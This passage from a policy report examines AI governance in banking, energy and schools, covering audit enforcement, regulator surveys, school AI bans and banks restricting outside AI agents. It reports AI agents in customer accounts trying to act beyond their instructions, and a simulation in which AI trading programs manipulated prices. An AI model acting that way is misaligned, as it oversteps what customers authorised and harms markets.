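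A later review by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two about automated employment decision tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

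Three lessons carry over to banks, energy companies and schools:

- **Coverage.** If an institution can decide privately that a law does not apply, many will. The AI Act is better in this respect, because a provider that claims an exemption for a listed system must register it.
- **Complaints.** People rarely complain about a tool they do not know about. This applies to a refused borrower or an undermarked pupil as much as to a job applicant.
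- **Results.** Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio between groups. An employer can therefore publish a terrible result and comply, although the result may help someone sue it under discrimination law. That gives employers with bad results a reason to avoid the audit.

The low rate of compliance is less likely to apply to banks, because they have examiners who visit regularly and can demand an audit report. Most employers in New York have no such supervisor, and schools that buy marking software are more like those employers than like banks.

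Audits have found more when the regulator had access to the companies. The UK's Information Commissioner audited providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations in *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). The companies accepted all of them at least in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. The companies had agreed to take part, so the least careful ones may have stayed away.

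### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor.

The strongest evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a random half of the plants, the researchers:

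1. assigned auditors at random
2. paid them a fixed fee from a central fund
3. had someone else repeat a sample of their measurements
4. in the second year, also paid them more for accurate reports

These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants themselves reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

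A state education department could copy the first three changes for AI essay markers by charging every vendor the same audit fee, assigning the auditor itself and having a second auditor repeat one audit in ten. Vendors could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, and careless auditors would risk being caught.

The fourth change and the repeat checks would be harder to copy, because both need a correct answer to compare with. Gujarat had a legal limit on each pollutant and instruments to measure it, but AI auditors often lack both. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the New York system and found that the system had not settled basic matters, such as which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

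Without agreed criteria, two honest auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. For example, one might pass a credit model because its scores are equally well calibrated across groups, while the other might fail it because its error rates differ between those groups. An audit report is therefore of little use unless it states the measure, the pass mark and who set it, and lists any records the auditor requested but did not receive.

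## What banks, energy companies and schools do in practice

Auditors and examiners rarely publish what they find inside a single bank or school, so most evidence on daily practice comes from surveys in which institutions describe themselves. Institutions with weak controls have little reason to answer, or to answer frankly, so survey figures on governance are probably a bit too favourable.

### AI agents in British finance

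The most detailed recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 86% of them used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators caution that the respondents and scope have changed, so some of the rise may not be real.

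Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
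| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The 2024 edition also put full autonomy at 2%, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

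Adoption figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, far below the regulators' figure of 75%. Firm size probably explains much of the gap, since larger firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and each firm counts once regardless of how many staff it has.

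A firm described as adopting AI may only be experimenting with it. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which around 80% of financial firms were adopting AI, but reports a significant gap between firms running early experiments and those that had integrated AI across the institution. The EU's insurance supervisor reported in April 2024 that half of European non-life insurers used AI, compared with 24% of life insurers.

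### Policies, checks and understanding

DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms answering the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and the same was true of periodic reviews and of tests for data leakage. Without monitoring, a firm with a policy may not learn that its credit model has drifted until customers complain.

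Many firms also admit that they don't fully understand the AI they use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding, while 34% reported a complete one. The newer survey suggests that the main problem is systems bought from vendors. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

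Firms are buying more of the systems they depend on most. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. In 2026, many firms apparently accepted suppliers' assurances unchecked, as the TSB executive had.

American regulators have begun asking whether banks use technology developed in China, Anand and colleagues report. A bank can easily check its own purchases, but it may not know that the vendor of its payslip reader built the tool on a Chinese open-weight model.

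### Little data on energy

Energy has no comparable survey. NERC questioned control rooms in 2024 and established that some used AI, but not how many or with what controls. In April 2026, Britain's energy department was reviewing the use of AI in electricity networks and expected to publish an AI strategy in the autumn, according to techUK's *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026). The review's results do not appear to be public yet.

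techUK, a trade body for technology companies, says AI is already improving forecasting and automation, and that some projects are moving from pilots to wide deployment. It cites an estimate by Britain's electricity system operator that predictive maintenance could save the economy around £5.5 billion by 2030. That is a forecast of what the technology might do, and it reveals nothing about how many companies validate their maintenance models or compare the predictions with actual breakdowns.

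### Teachers ahead of their schools

More American teachers use AI than have been trained in it by their schools. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, in which 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school. These figures imply that at least about 35% of all teachers used AI without either.

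At least 37 states have official AI guidance for schools, according to *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Training is up to the districts. In national surveys by RAND, a research institute, the share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later. Among districts with little poverty it was 67%, compared with 39% in the poorest group.

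Good data on vetting are harder to find, but the size of the job suggests that much of it goes undone. The education software company Instructure counted an average of 2,739 different digital tools per American school district in 2023–24. At two hours per tool, checking them all once would take a district about 5,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for three people. A tool would need checking again whenever its vendor added an AI feature.

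### Limited internal use

Many financial firms that are unsure about AI still use it widely but do not let it make the final decision. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, for example, do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网.

Some evidence supports this caution. A Wharton School study simulated AI programs trading with one another and found that they could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by reacting repeatedly to each other's moves. The simulation shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is in a real market.

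The weakness of this approach is that people keep control of one decision while the firm comes to depend on AI for everything around it. A trader who approves each order still relies on the software that calculated the risk. Among the British firms, three companies account for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing suppliers, and a trader's approval doesn't reduce that dependence. The trader may also spend only a minute on each approval, which would create the same problems as other one-minute approvals.

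### Staged approval

Other institutions introduce AI gradually and test it at each stage. The tool for filling gaps in old equipment records, for example, was still a pilot when an energy company and its technology partner took it to Ofgem's AI Reg Lab. Ofgem reports that, besides raising the risk of invented data, participants wanted a full audit trail showing what the tool had changed, why, and how reliable each change was likely to be. They worried that confidential data could leak between customers of a shared cloud service. They also noted that some essential knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced staff, who would be best at spotting a false record.

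The company received advice but no approval, because taking part implies neither authorisation nor endorsement. Ofgem can therefore still act if the tool fails, and the company carries the same legal risk as one that never sought advice. Outsiders learn little, because the published findings are anonymous and contain no error rates.

In finance, the FCA runs a scheme called AI Live Testing. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on this scheme and the FCA's other work with firms for its examples. At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that they preferred the FCA's testing schemes to a separate PRA scheme, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

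A pilot of an AI system can protect people only if poor results can stop the system from being adopted. If a school tries an AI essay marker for a term without first deciding what error rate would end the trial, it will probably keep the marker, because teachers will have got used to it by then.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City banned student-facing tools through 8th grade (roughly age 14) for one year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Education Week). Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Some high schools will pilot a few approved tools under supervision, and teachers may still use AI for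 lesson planning and operational tasks.

Los Angeles's one-year moratorium covers a wider age range, applying to all of the district's roughly 378,000 pupils, but only on district devices. It surprised even some district officials, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

New York's earlier draft, from March, was much looser. It sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours and put almost all student use under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Parents objected strongly, and the schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The objection had merit because a single teacher can't easily judge how a vendor handles pupils' data.

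Merod (2026) reports in *A summer of AI bans in schools* that campaigners and parents gave three main reasons for a pause: pupils' data, their well-being, and doubt about whether AI improves learning. The concern about data is the strongest. A district that does not know where its pupils' essays go should stop sending them until it finds out. The doubt about learning also justifies caution, but a ban does not resolve it, because a school cannot produce evidence about AI without using it.

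Critics have attacked the bans from several directions:

- **Enforcement.** Turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and may be impossible, according to Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Google plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI, as Jiang (2026) reports in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, which would help with Google's products.
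- **Use at home.** Pupils can open a chatbot on their own phones, as the education blogger Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*. Ross would put more effort into teaching them when not to use it.
- **Vendors.** The president of New York's teachers' union wants the city to demand safeguards from the companies it buys from, so that schools don't have to work out afterwards whether a product fits the policy.
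- **Scope.** The coalition that campaigned for New York's moratorium objects to the high-school pilots, the loose limits on staff and the lack of measures for evaluating tools.

The complaint about measures seems the most important. Both districts banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and New York had dropped its ban by May. If they reach next summer without having decided what a tool must be shown to do, they will again have to choose between acting on parents' fears and trusting vendors' promises. New York could use its pilots to test the tools, for example by randomly choosing which interested high schools get them first and comparing their pupils' unaided work with that of the other schools at the end of the year.

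It is unclear whether the bans cover the essay-marking tool. Pupils never use it themselves, so it may not count as student-facing, but marking is not clearly planning or an operational task either.

### Banks' limits on outside agents

American banks also face questions about their customers' personal AI assistants. Customers can now ask these assistants to pay bills or move savings, and some have shared their bank passwords with them.

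In October 2026 several large banks restricted AI agents' access to customer accounts. Citi does not let third-party agents log in or carry out transactions, though customers can still give certain providers read-only access to their data. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise, and it believes a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" and is first building its own protective tools. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) also reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

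If a customer has shared a password with an AI agent, the bank cannot treat the agent's transactions as unauthorised, according to an industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The customer could therefore have trouble getting the money back.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Hale (2026) reported in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that agents had already got into accounts, and unnamed sources told Axios that some had tried to act independently of their instructions. But a person familiar with the matter said Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents, and the head of the broker Charles Schwab said the number it blocked each day was "not many". A low count is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password can look like the customer.

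Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move the money to an account paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $20,000, a customer would earn $800 a year at 4% instead of $20. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo calculated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. That is close to a worst case, since many customers would never bother to move their money.

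The two motives can be told apart when an agent prepares a transfer to a customer's own savings account elsewhere and waits for the customer to confirm it in the bank's app. This meets Bank of America's demand for human approval, and the agent needs no password. A bank that still refused the transfer would mostly be protecting its deposits.

### Whether rules slow adoption

Regulation is only one of several obstacles that firms report. In the 2026 survey, 40% cited information security and operational resilience as major constraints on adopting third-party AI, and 34% cited the limited transparency of outside systems. In 2024, firms named data protection as the largest regulatory constraint and the safety and robustness of models as the largest non-regulatory one.

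At the roundtables, banks and insurers broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. This is weak evidence that the current rules cost little to follow, because firms have a reason not to criticize their own supervisor and few industries ask for more regulation.

In an experiment reported in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues showed randomly chosen American managers information about possible AI rules. These managers then gave more weight to safety and bias, but they intended to adopt less AI and to spend more on strategy and less on training and software. The study measured only stated intentions, which managers may not act on.

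Finance is among the most closely supervised parts of the British economy, yet its AI adoption rate was 21%, compared with 16% overall. This offers little support for the idea that supervision slows adoption. But banks also have more data and money than most firms, so the comparison can't show how much AI they would have adopted under lighter rules.

The clearest before-and-after evidence concerns privacy law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the GDPR took effect, and that new apps entered at half the previous rate. Some of those exits may have been desirable. The result is still a warning for schools, because the typical vendor of essay-marking software is more like a small app developer than a bank.

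### Estimates of compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act date from 2021 and concern the first draft:

| Who made the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| European Commission, for the provider of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000–7,000 to meet the requirements, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification |
| European Commission, for a deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year for human oversight |
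| Center for Data Innovation, for a business with a turnover of €10 million | Up to €400,000 for one high-risk system |

The vendor of the essay marker would spend 5–9% of the system's value on compliance, according to the Commission's figures. The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a think tank that receives money from technology companies, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study replied that the €400,000 figure assumed a company that had to build a quality management system from nothing.

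The Commission was proposing the law, so it had a reason to keep its cost estimate low, and its figure of €8,000 for oversight does look low. At €40 an hour, that pays for 200 hours, which the three reviewers at the bank with 1,200 decisions a day would use up in ten working days. Nobody can yet compare either estimate with real spending, because the high-risk duties have not started.

### Whether rules improve results

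Studies that compare institutions' results before and after a rule on models are even harder to find. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), one of the best, used data on individual German loans. From 2007, banks with their supervisor's approval could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The lower the estimated risk, the less capital they needed. The banks systematically underestimated risk, especially where they had more to gain from doing so. Large banks benefited at the expense of small ones, which mostly could not afford such models.

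These models had passed official scrutiny, so the study is a reason not to assume that approved models don't understate risk. The findings are less relevant to models that banks use for their own loan decisions, where underestimating risk costs them money.

The Federal Reserve could study the effect of the change from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2 by comparing how far banks' predicted defaults were from actual defaults before and after April 2026. It would need several years of data, which outside researchers mostly cannot access.

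### What older risk departments are worth

Banks have a clear advantage in checking conventional models. A large bank already has validators, a model inventory and a committee that can refuse a launch. A grid operator has something similar for physical equipment, and its engineers are used to running a new tool alongside the old one. Schools usually lack both the staff and the procedures for this kind of checking.

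The advantage shrinks with newer systems. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, and a validator who knows how to test a credit model on held-back loans may never have tested a summary for omissions. What carries over is mostly the practice of giving someone other than the system's owner the job of asking for evidence. Only about half the firms monitor their AI, which suggests that even this does not happen automatically.

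Small institutions lack the staff to validate AI models, and sometimes their regulator lacks the power to help. In May 2025, GAO reported that the agency supervising American credit unions had only limited guidance on model risk and no authority to examine the technology companies that serve them. A small credit union that buys its credit model has no validators of its own, and its supervisor can't examine the vendor. Poorer school districts are in a similar position, since their staff get less training but use the same 2,700 tools.

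### Staff use of unapproved tools

Surveys of institutions also miss AI use that the institution doesn't know about. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Some had uploaded sensitive company information to free public chatbots. The survey covered all industries, and the share in banking may be lower because banks block more websites than most employers.

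FF News' *New Smarsh UK Survey Shows AI Adoption Surges in Financial Services* describes a survey of 2,000 British finance and insurance employees, who saw risks in their firms' failure to deal with training, privacy and compliance. Smarsh sells software for monitoring staff communications, so it benefits from such worries.

A compliance officer answering a questionnaire can report only the AI tools in the inventory. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's payslips into a free chatbot and types the answer into the approved system, the bank's records show the answer as the officer's own judgement. The bank has not validated the chatbot and has no log of its use, and the notice to a refused applicant may give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

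The bank can search its network traffic for AI services missing from the inventory, though this won't catch use on personal phones. It should also ask why staff went around the rules. Often the approved tool is worse, or the review of a better one has taken six months. A quick check for low-risk uses would give staff less reason to go around the rules.
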